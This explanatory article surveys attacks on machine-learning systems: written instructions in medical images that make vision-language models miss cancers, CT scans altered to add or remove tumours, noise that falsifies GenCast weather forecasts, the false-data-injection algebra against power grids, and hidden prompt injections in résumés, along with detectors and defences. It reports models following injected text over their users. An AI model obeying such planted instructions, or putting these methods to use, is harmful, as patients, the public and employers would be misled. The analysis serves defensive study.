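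More recent medical models are no more robust unless their developers train them to resist attacks. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested the same kind of noise attack on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Models with ordinary medical training did well on clean images, but their accuracy fell to about 25% or 26% under attack. Models trained on attacked images stayed accurate. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports a black-box attack that works on a range of such models and six types of medical image. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind left distortions that clinicians could easily spot, while the new one is imperceptible and produces wrong diagnoses that are clinically plausible. A plausible error is more useful to a fraudster because it gives the doctor less reason to look at the image.

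### Instructions written into the picture

A vision-language model reads any writing in a picture and may follow it as an instruction. Exploiting this is a form of prompt injection that requires no mathematics and no access to the model. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested it on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They used pictures from 18 patients with confirmed cancers: liver scans, photographs of melanomas, views from inside the gut and stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the picture, with or without an added sentence telling it to report a healthy organ.

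When the sentence was added, the share of cancers the models missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

These averages cover 594 attacks, not all of them hidden. In some, the researchers typed the sentence into the chat, and in others they put it in the picture in large, clear letters. The covert versions used tiny letters, or near-black letters on black. Clusmann and colleagues describe these as not obvious to a human observer, but they report no test with observers. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with the covert writing as with the clear writing. With near-black letters, though, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers, fewer than with no instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33%. The numbers are small, but writing too faint for a person may also be too faint for some models.

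The writing sat on a plain background added to the picture, so the tumour remained fully visible to any doctor who opened the file. A second model may not provide the same protection. Clusmann and colleagues gave another copy of each model the picture and the first answer, and told it to look for malicious content. This didn't help for three of the four models. A reminder to follow the highest ethical standards helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

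All of these models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) included some newer ones, though not the latest, and used 100 video clips with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. False text that stayed on screen throughout the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. False text could also make the models report bleeding where there was none. Clusmann's team could not measure false alarms like this because all their patients had cancer.

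Zhang's team then tried to disguise the text as the device information that a surgical screen normally displays. On ten clips that showed bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition rate fell from 100% to 93%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with conspicuous text. The disguise may be unnecessary, because the team expects an attacker to target the connection between the camera unit and the model. Altering the video there could leave the surgeon's screen unchanged, so the surgeon would not see even conspicuous text.

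Training can reduce the problem. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), most medical models, including ones that score well on standard tests, got markedly worse when given misleading information. Models trained to resist it were less affected, even on types of image that this training had not covered.

### Tumours added and removed

A computed tomography (CT) scan is a stack of X-ray slices that form a three-dimensional picture. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds lung cancer to a scan or removes it. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks the middle, and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A network trained on cancers fills the gap with a tumour, while one trained on tiny harmless spots fills it with what looks like healthy lung. The software then adds grain to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

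Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 scans, 60 of them altered, without knowing the purpose of the study. On the genuine scans, they found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and never reported one that wasn't there. On the altered scans, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour. Of the patients whose tumour the software had removed from the scan, they judged 94% healthy, though the study's table of results gives 90% (81 of 90 readings). An award-winning screening model reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removals.

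The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added tumours still deceived them in 9 of 15 readings (60%), and the removals in 13 of 15 (87%). Each figure comes from only five scans. The warning clearly helped with additions but did little for removals, which leave the reader nothing suspicious to examine.

Warning doctors about altered scans also leads them to doubt genuine ones. In a further test, one of the radiologists looked at ten scans with crudely pasted tumours and ten with real ones. The radiologist caught every fake but also labelled three of the real cancers as fake, a mistake that could leave a patient untreated in a hospital.

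Fabricating a whole medical image now takes little skill. In a study described in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists viewed a mix of real X-rays and ones made with ChatGPT. Only 41% noticed the fakes unprompted. Once told that some images were fake, they distinguished them from real ones with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and years of experience made no difference. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, they diagnosed the conditions shown, including fractures that no patient had, with about 92% accuracy on both fake and real images.

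A second opinion can't correct the diagnosis if an attacker has removed a tumour from the scan, because the second radiologist sees the same clean lung as the first. Added noise or writing may make a model miss a tumour, but a radiologist who looks at the picture can still see it. The readers in the *CT-GAN* study agreed closely with one another, which doctors would normally find reassuring, but they agreed because they were all looking at the same false scan. Correcting the error requires evidence from outside the image, such as a new scan, an older one of the same patient, a tissue sample, or a copy that the scanner signed when it took the picture.

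Doctors are more likely to seek such evidence when a tumour appears than when one disappears. The radiologists in Mirsky's study wanted follow-up for every patient with an added tumour, and immediate surgery or a biopsy for a third of them. A biopsy would find no cancer, but only after the patient had been frightened and had undergone the procedure. When a tumour has been removed from a scan, nobody sees a reason to order another test, so the error may last until the patient has symptoms. Follow-up scans may not expose an added tumour either, because Mirsky and colleagues found that an attacker with lasting access could make it appear to grow from one scan to the next.

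### Whether anyone has done it

None of these studies documents a real attack on a medical model in use. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Clusmann, Zhang and their colleagues simulated attacks.

The closest thing to an attack on a working hospital is a test by Mirsky and colleagues. They covertly connected a small device to the network of a hospital's CT scanner, then intercepted and altered scans on their way to storage. They succeeded because the hospital did not encrypt this traffic. The supplier of the storage software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals don't enable encryption because "it is not common practice". The test shows that one hospital was vulnerable to such an attack in 2019, but not how many are now.

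The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Adding noise to a borderline picture of a mole could lead to an operation that a reasonable doctor might have approved anyway, so an investigator would have little to find. On the other hand, a dishonest clinic can bill for a more expensive procedure without learning anything about neural networks, and it has no need to alter images as long as that works.

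### Doctors who see the model's answer first

A doctor can correct an error caused by noise or hidden writing only if she forms her own view of the image. Many systems show her the model's answer beside the image, and people tend to give such answers too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias. The most alarming figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

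The researchers invented those suggestions and made them wrong unusually often. More recent studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathologists, wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in about 7% of cases, and participants relied on the advice more when time was short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

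A large pathology trial shows how hard the bias is to measure. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120. Blind trust in the model can't explain all 93, because in 81 of them the pathologists also got the case wrong without the model, so these were probably hard cases. In the other 12, they were right without the model and wrong with it.

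An attacker can choose images that doctors would otherwise read correctly, so the relevant measure is how often doctors give up a right answer. In the trial, pathologists did so in 12 of 120 readings. They can have been right without the model in at most 39 readings, made up of those 12 and the 27 where they didn't repeat the model's error. They therefore gave up the right answer at least 31% of the time, though the numbers are small and some of the 12 may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same case. A protection that may fail a third of the time or more is much weaker than a hand count of ballots.

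Breast screening offers a more direct test, because two readers commonly check each mammogram and the second can see what the first decided. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compares second readers who followed a radiologist with second readers who followed an AI. On their own, the AI found 83.6% of cancers and the radiologists found 84.3%. After the second reading, the share was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The second readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms and raised overall accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8%. But they only slightly increased the share of cancers found, and an attacker would be trying to make the system miss cancers.

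Doctors don't always accept the software's reading. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. This count leaves out the occasions when most of them went along with a mistake. Using the software also raised a measure of the radiologists' agreement on each examination from 0.52 to 0.74. Closer agreement is welcome when the software is right, but if somebody has tampered with the image it reads, several doctors may make the same mistake, and a second opinion may not catch it.

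In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made readers less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. A second reader who sees the first answer before looking at the image is therefore not independent, even if that answer comes from a colleague instead of a model.

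A doctor can record her own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays did this, and their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Only their first answers were independent of the AI. A hospital that stores both answers can list every case in which a doctor changed a diagnosis to match the model, and have someone who has seen neither answer reread those images. An attacker who used noise or hidden writing to mislead the model would then have to mislead this reader too. If the attacker had removed a tumour from the scan, the reader would not see it either.

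## Sensor readings that feed forecasts and controllers

Weather forecasts, power grids and driverless cars rely on sensor readings that no person inspects one by one. A forecast starts from millions of readings, which software combines before a forecaster sees a map. A doctor who doubts a model's answer can look at the scan, but nobody can check a forecast's readings that way. People are therefore unlikely to spot altered readings by eye, but an attacker still has to get past automatic checks and whatever else people consult before they act.

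### How readings become a forecast

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a forecasting model developed by Google. GenCast learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, whereas traditional forecasting programs simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Models like GenCast can produce a forecast in less than ten minutes on a single computer.

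Readings come from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and land stations, with satellites supplying about 90% of the data. The readings rarely fall on the model's grid points, so software estimates the value at each point by combining nearby readings with a short forecast made from earlier data. This step is called data assimilation. In the version that Imgrund and his co-authors tested, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables.

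GenCast takes two successive grids and predicts the next one, 12 hours ahead. It starts from random noise and, guided by the two grids, removes the noise in steps until a plausible state of the weather remains. It then repeats the process with its own prediction as an input, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds. Each run starts from different noise and gives a different forecast, and forecasters compare several runs to judge how certain the forecast is.

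### Noise within the normal error

The attacker in this study controls some of the data, for example from one satellite, and has a copy of the model. This white-box access is realistic because developers usually publish leading weather models. The attacker picks a place, a time and a false forecast, then calculates small changes to the two input grids that will make the model produce that forecast. Each change is tiny, as with the pixels in an attack on an image, but they all move the forecast in the same direction.

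The team estimated how much an attacker could tamper with one satellite's data without being noticed. About 100 satellites feed the system at the European forecasting centre ECMWF, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. To be cautious, the team let the attacker increase the noise by at most 0.25%, measured against the usual error of a short forecast. The experiments limit the size of the changes but not their number, and the attacker can spread them over the whole globe, although the team also describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

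The added noise is probably larger than the 0.25% figure suggests. Independent errors combine by their squares, so noise 7% as large as the existing error raises the total error by only 0.25% (√(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025). Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) re-ran the attack in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* and reported its original budget as 0.07 in normalised units, which fits the 7% figure.

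Imgrund's team randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a time in 2022 for each. They tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. On average, a noise increase of about 0.08% was enough for wind and heat, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 24.6°C to the forecast temperature and 221 millimetres to the rain expected in 12 hours. It raised the average wind by 30.7 metres per second, comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane.

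The attack could also hide real events. The team altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters. In the false forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the storm rained itself out over the ocean before reaching land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the predicted path no longer led to New Orleans. The third attempt removed the European heat wave of 2006 but went too far, predicting 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. A forecaster would surely question such low temperatures during a heat wave, though the attacker could have aimed for more ordinary ones.

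Imgrund and colleagues then looked for the altered inputs with a chi-square test, which checks whether values scatter more widely than their normal error allows. Detection rates stayed below 3.1%, even under ideal conditions for the defender. Rates this low are to be expected if the attack raises the total scatter by a quarter of a percent or less. The harm comes from the pattern of the changes, but the test measures only their overall size.

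*Forecasting Fails* (2025) and *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) also report that small input changes can make machine-learning weather models produce wrong forecasts, so GenCast is not the only model with this weakness.

Imgrund's team ran all its experiments as simulations on archived data and altered the grid after assimilation. A real attacker who controlled one satellite would have to produce those grid values indirectly, through software that weighs the satellite's readings against all the others. The study is good evidence that the model is fragile, but weaker evidence that controlling one satellite would be enough to exploit it.

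### What a meteorologist might notice

Ueyama and his co-authors were looking for changes to the real atmosphere that might weaken heavy rain, and used the attack as a comparison. They applied a restricted version of it to 219 extreme rain events, altering only temperature and wind at a single time. This cut the forecast rain in the target areas by 95% on average, but it left traces that a test of scatter would miss. The changes were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In some cases the rain disappeared from the forecast with no effect on neighbouring areas.

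The team also fed the altered data to GraphCast, a learned model with a different design. The attack reduced the forecast rain in examples from India and Brazil but did not reduce it enough in one from Japan. Three examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a second learned model may repeat the first one's mistake. A physics-based program might be a better check, because it can quickly damp changes that don't respect the balance of forces in the atmosphere. Ueyama and colleagues leave that test to future work.

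An attacker who knew that forecasters were checking for implausible changes could also avoid some of these traces by borrowing a method that Ueyama and colleagues propose for a benign purpose, weather control. The method guides GenCast while it removes noise, so that the result stays closer to real weather. It made smaller changes than the attack, concentrated them in the lower and middle layers, and moved rain to neighboring areas instead of deleting it. At one setting it still cut the forecast rain by 80% and brought every extreme point in the target areas below the threshold. It also transferred to GraphCast better than the attack did.

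### When false readings agree with one another

Power grid operators rely on false readings contradicting true ones. They have more meters than they strictly need, and software calculates which state of the grid best fits all the readings. If the fit is poor, the software raises an alarm. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can falsify readings without triggering the alarm, though the result doesn't involve machine learning.

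Let z be the list of meter readings and x the unknown state of the grid. In the simplified model that engineers often use,

z = Hx + e,

where H is a table of numbers that gives what every meter should read in any given state, and e is the measurement error. The software's best estimate of the state is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to the more precise meters. The part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain, z − Hx̂, is called the residual. The software raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

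Now the attacker picks any error c that he wants in the estimated state, and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by H leaves c unchanged. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

A grid might have two unknown quantities and three meters, which measure the first quantity, the second, and the first minus the second. True readings of 5, 3 and 2 agree. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 6, the readings conflict, because 6 − 3 is not 2. If the attacker also raises the third reading to 3, they agree again, and the operator believes the first quantity is 6.

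The attacker must know H and control every meter whose reading must change. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, he usually needed to control only ten to put a chosen error into one state variable. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that H changes with maintenance and equipment failures, that normally only control centres have the current version, and that many meters are in protected substations. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids, which may limit the damage. Experienced operators may also notice something odd.

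The algebra also shows that the operator can block the attack by securing enough meters for their readings alone to determine the whole state. Any non-zero c would then require a change to at least one secured meter. In the small example, securing the first two meters is enough, because the attacker can't alter either quantity and a false reading on the last meter will conflict with the secured readings. Extra meters that the attacker can also reach don't add protection.

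False readings in the power grid can be far from the truth and still pass the checks because they are consistent with one another. In the weather study, the attacker may control only a small part of the data, so he keeps his changes within the error that the system tolerates and relies on the model to amplify them.

### Errors that build up over a sequence of decisions

GenCast amplifies small changes partly because it feeds each prediction into the next round. Assimilation may prolong the effect because it also uses a short forecast from earlier data. A false value can therefore influence the next grid after the false readings have stopped, although new accurate readings reduce the error.

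Controllers have a similar problem. If a car's heading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the car drifts about 17 centimetres off course in 100 metres, which hardly matters. After a kilometre without correction, it is 1.7 metres off, perhaps half a lane. No single reading looks alarming, and each steering decision is reasonable given the one before. A camera that detects the lane markings can correct the accumulated error, unless the attack affects the camera too.

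Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a way to plan such attacks over many steps. They describe a cyber-physical system, in which software reads sensors and acts on machinery, as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Their example is a simplified driverless car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. At each step, the attacker tries to make the car take a particular action and succeeds with a known probability. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done without the attack.

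Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car keeping its lane has a 2% chance of slowing down at each step, and an attacker has a 10% chance of forcing it to. The combined chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8% per step. Over 20 steps, the attack raises the chance that the car slows down at least once from 33% to 92%. So an attack that fails nine times out of ten can be quite dependable if the attacker can keep trying and nobody reacts to the failures.

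An attacker's best move may depend on sensors that the car will use only later. Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop. A fake obstacle may be enough if the car tends to brake for obstacles, but if it tends to drive around them, he has to simulate a blockage across several lanes. His choice also depends on how easily he can deceive the sensors that the car uses while decelerating or parking.

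The work-in-progress paper by Choi and colleagues presents three illustrative set-ups. It reports no experiments on a real car or a trained model, so the success probabilities are assumptions. Choi and colleagues suggest that designers might make a system harder to steer by changing its states and rules, but they leave the question open and test no defence. They cite earlier attacks that misled systems which combine several sensors for robustness, so redundancy has already failed in some experiments on driverless cars.

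### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

An apparent real-world attack on a sensor in April 2026 required no knowledge of any model. Polymarket, a betting platform, used readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reading there jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April. A similar spike had occurred on 6 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winning bets of $14,000 and $20,000 on the two days.

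France's weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports appeared.

Redundant sensors worked well here. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change, which contradicted the false reading. A humidity sensor beside the thermometer might have seemed to confirm it, because humidity at the airport station plunged at about the same time, but warming the air also lowers its relative humidity. People also had reasons to check the readings. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who was among those who reported the spikes, monitors the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically under set weather conditions.

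The bets had depended on one thermometer. Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport on 19 April, but critics pointed out that the bets still relied on a single source of data. According to Ta Nea, Polymarket did not reverse the payouts despite the detection.

### Checks before the storm and after it

Neighbouring thermometers can expose a false temperature within minutes, but until a storm arrives, forecasters can check a forecast of it only against other forecasts. Forecasting centres use much of the same satellite data, so false readings could reach several of them. Noise computed for one model may have less effect on another, as in the Japanese example, and probably least on a physics-based program. Even then, forecasts of a storm's path often differ without any attack, so a disagreement gives forecasters reason to look more closely but doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

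Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. A less drastic precaution would be to keep running a physics-based forecast alongside the learned one and have a person examine large differences before deciding whether to issue a warning. Nobody has tested this against the attack, but a centre that replaced its physics-based program would have no second forecast to check the learned one against.

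Frequent updates also make attacks harder. Centres issue new forecasts as fresh readings arrive, so an attacker who wants to hide a hurricane until it is too late to evacuate would have to falsify one forecast after another. The experiments falsified one forecast at a time, so they don't show how long an attacker could keep doing this.

Forecasts can eventually be checked against the weather, which no attacker can alter. But while a hand audit of ballots can correct the count before the winner takes office, a storm shows that a forecast was false only after people have left the city or stayed in it. Even then, the error may not reveal the attack, because forecasts based on sound data also fail. Routine tampering might show up in the records as an unusual run of errors in one region or whenever a particular satellite contributed data, but a single falsified hurricane forecast would look like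 an ordinary bad one.

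## Hidden text in résumés

Some job applicants add text to their résumés that recruiters do not see but screening software extracts, hoping the software will rank them higher. Researchers staged nearly all the attacks on ballots, scans and forecasts themselves, but the counts of hidden text in résumés come from working hiring systems. It is harder to establish whether the trick wins anyone an interview.

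### Two readings of one file

A PDF file is essentially a list of drawing instructions. It gives each run of characters a font, size, colour and position, and a viewing program draws them on the page in order. Extraction software collects the characters without drawing them. It therefore picks up white text on a white background just as it does black text, along with text that is microscopic, beyond the edge of the page, behind a picture, or in a layer that the viewing program does not display.

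Text can also be invisible for innocent reasons. A scanned page often has a layer of recognised text behind the image to make the page searchable, and templates and file converters leave fragments of hidden text in documents.

Older screening systems search a résumé's extracted text for keywords, while newer ones pass the text to a language model together with the job description. Applicants have hidden keywords in résumés for decades, since job boards first became popular, according to RecruitingDaily. More recently, applicants have also hidden commands addressed to a chatbot, and researchers have hidden similar commands in scientific papers.

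The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to praise the candidate. He saw it only because he had turned all the text in the file black.

### How many applicants do it

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting platform. Of these, 83,277 passed through the company's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 came from the applicant-tracking systems of several providers and date from July 2019 to December 2025. The team's software flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total, with 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%).

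Few of the flagged résumés contain an instruction to the software. In 90.5% of those in the matching dataset, and 95.7% in the tracking dataset, the hidden text consists only of professional content, such as lists of skills, invented work experience, certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. That leaves roughly 140 résumés with an instruction, or about one in 1,400 overall.

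Zhang and colleagues count both hidden commands and hidden lists of skills as prompt injection, but a list of skills can mislead an ordinary keyword search just as well. They found such lists in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. They also suggest that applicants might still prefer keywords because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job's requirements. A command may be dropped during sorting, while a false skill goes into the skills field.

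The share of flagged résumés in the tracking dataset stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection, though they did not test this. In the matching dataset, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% between mid-2024 and late 2025. The number of manipulated résumés in the matching product still grew, because the company received more résumés overall.

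Other estimates vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse, which handles some 300 million applications a year, told reporters that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup put the figure at roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, though The Independent reports that the firm's head of data science expected only a "single digit percentage" among all résumés. The news reports give no error rate for either company's software, and errors can greatly inflate an estimate. If 1% of applicants hide text, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 9% of honest résumés, it will flag about 10% of all résumés.

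In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text of this kind. Some of the gap between 41% and 1% may arise because the survey counted people while the platforms counted résumés, and someone who used hidden text once may have sent dozens of ordinary applications. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, or the platforms may be failing to detect much of the hidden text.

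### Software that looks for hidden text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. One starts by applying rules to every piece of text in the file, checking its font size and then the distance between its colour and the background colour. The software calculates this distance by treating the amounts of red, green and blue as coordinates, so black text on white scores about 442 and white on white scores 0. It also draws the small region of the page where the text should appear, and measures how much the brightness varies there and what share of the pixels differ from the background. These two checks can catch text that has an ordinary size and colour but is invisible, for instance because it is transparent.

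If a passage fails any of these checks, the detector sends it to a language model, GPT-5 in this study, which classifies it as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident. Only about 2% of résumés reach this step. The detector flags a résumé if it contains even one manipulative passage, and reports where the passage is so that a person can check it.

The other detector turns every page into a picture, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can process images. The model looks for passages that are in the text but not in the picture, and judges whether somebody hid them deliberately. This method doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text, so it may also catch ways that nobody has thought of yet.

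Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the matching dataset. The comparison timed out on many of the others, most of them unusually long. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

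These counts give the precision, which is the share of flagged résumés that are manipulated. The rule-based detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If all of the 517 and 60% of the 276 are manipulated, about 683 of the flags are correct, a precision of 86.1%. For the comparison, 517 + 41 = 558 of 602 flags are correct, or 92.7%.

The two detectors seldom make the same mistake, so agreement between them is strong evidence that a flag is correct. The rules wrongly flag decorative text in the background colour, remains of watermarks, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The comparison goes wrong when the model labels plainly visible text as hidden, mostly in long documents.

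The rule-based detector takes 1.35 seconds per résumé and costs about a hundredth of a cent. The comparison takes 24.82 seconds and costs 1.34 cents. Checking 200,000 résumés would cost about $20 with the rules and $2,680 with the comparison. An employer could run the rules on every résumé and the comparison only on the 1% or so that the rules flag. Judging by the hand-checked samples, nearly all the résumés flagged by both detectors would be manipulated, but this procedure would miss about three in ten of the manipulated résumés that at least one detector would find if both were run on every résumé.

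Recall, the share of manipulated résumés that a detector finds, is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, and take this as a sign that misses are rare, but the sample is small. If 3% of the passed résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Three per cent of 61,151 is more than 1,800 résumés, over twice as many as the detectors found.

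The researchers call their 1% prevalence estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. But it also raises false alarms, which push the estimate up. If its precision were 86% throughout, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés would be real cases, a prevalence of 0.9%. The long-term trend comes from the tracking dataset, and nobody checked a sample of that dataset by hand.

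### When cheating is rare

To compare their detectors with existing ones, Zhang and colleagues put together 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were manipulated. They ran three general detectors that look for prompt injection in text alone. One of them, DataSentinel, is a language model trained to react strongly to injected instructions. It caught 87 of the 100 manipulated résumés (87% recall) but also flagged about 9,600 of the 9,900 honest ones (0.9% precision), so a recruiter who relied on it would have to read nearly all 10,000.

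DataSentinel did worse than random selection. It flagged about 97% of the honest résumés but only 87% of the manipulated ones. Only 0.9% of the résumés it flagged would be manipulated, compared with 1% of résumés the recruiter picked at random.

A much better detector would still have trouble, because honest résumés so greatly outnumber manipulated ones. Let b be the share of résumés that are manipulated, r the recall, and f the share of honest résumés that the detector wrongly flags. Then

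precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a detector finds 90% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the flagged applicants would be honest. If half of all résumés were manipulated, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The rule-based detector reaches a precision of 86% only because it wrongly flags so few honest résumés, about one in 550. At 300 million applications a year, the volume that Greenhouse handles, the same error rate would still produce more than half a million false accusations. A recruiter who looks at the flagged passage can dismiss a leftover watermark in a minute. According to The Star, however, some recruiters automatically reject applicants who try to trick their software, so an applicant whose template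 left a watermark might lose a job without learning why.

The remaining two general detectors had the opposite problem. PromptArmor caught 7 of the 100 manipulated résumés with 5 false alarms, and PromptGuard caught 5 with 6 false alarms. They look for commands, and most of the hidden text in résumés is a list of skills or a description of a job, which reads like any other part of a résumé once somebody has extracted it. What gives it away is that it isn't on the page, and a detector that receives only the text has no way of knowing that. (The test doesn't show how much better the two new detectors are, since its manipulated résumés were ones that both had already flagged.)

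### Whether the trick works

The hireEZ data can't show whether hidden text helped anybody. The résumés came without records of who was shortlisted, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on a live hiring system.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave a language model an advertisement for an IT support job and asked it to rank the résumés of ten invented candidates. They then added one sentence to a résumé and repeated the ranking to test the effect. The sentence either praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or commanded the model to place the candidate above all others, and neither version added a qualification. The researchers did not hide the sentences in a PDF, but once software has extracted hidden text, a model reads it the same way as visible text.

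In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, five candidates had ten years and the other five had five. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained when nobody else cheated.

| Candidate who cheats | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
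| More experienced, mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among equally qualified candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, hidden praise and a hidden command each came close to that gain, putting the candidate near the top. Praise usually had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the command moved a candidate up in 60% of them.

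Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the attack, and that a weaker candidate only occasionally overtakes a stronger one. Their figures for commands to DeepSeek-V3.2 do not fit that conclusion. If the model ranks the five less experienced candidates in places six to ten, they start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places moves a candidate who uses a command from there to between first and second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. The more experienced candidates gained less mainly because they had less room to rise.

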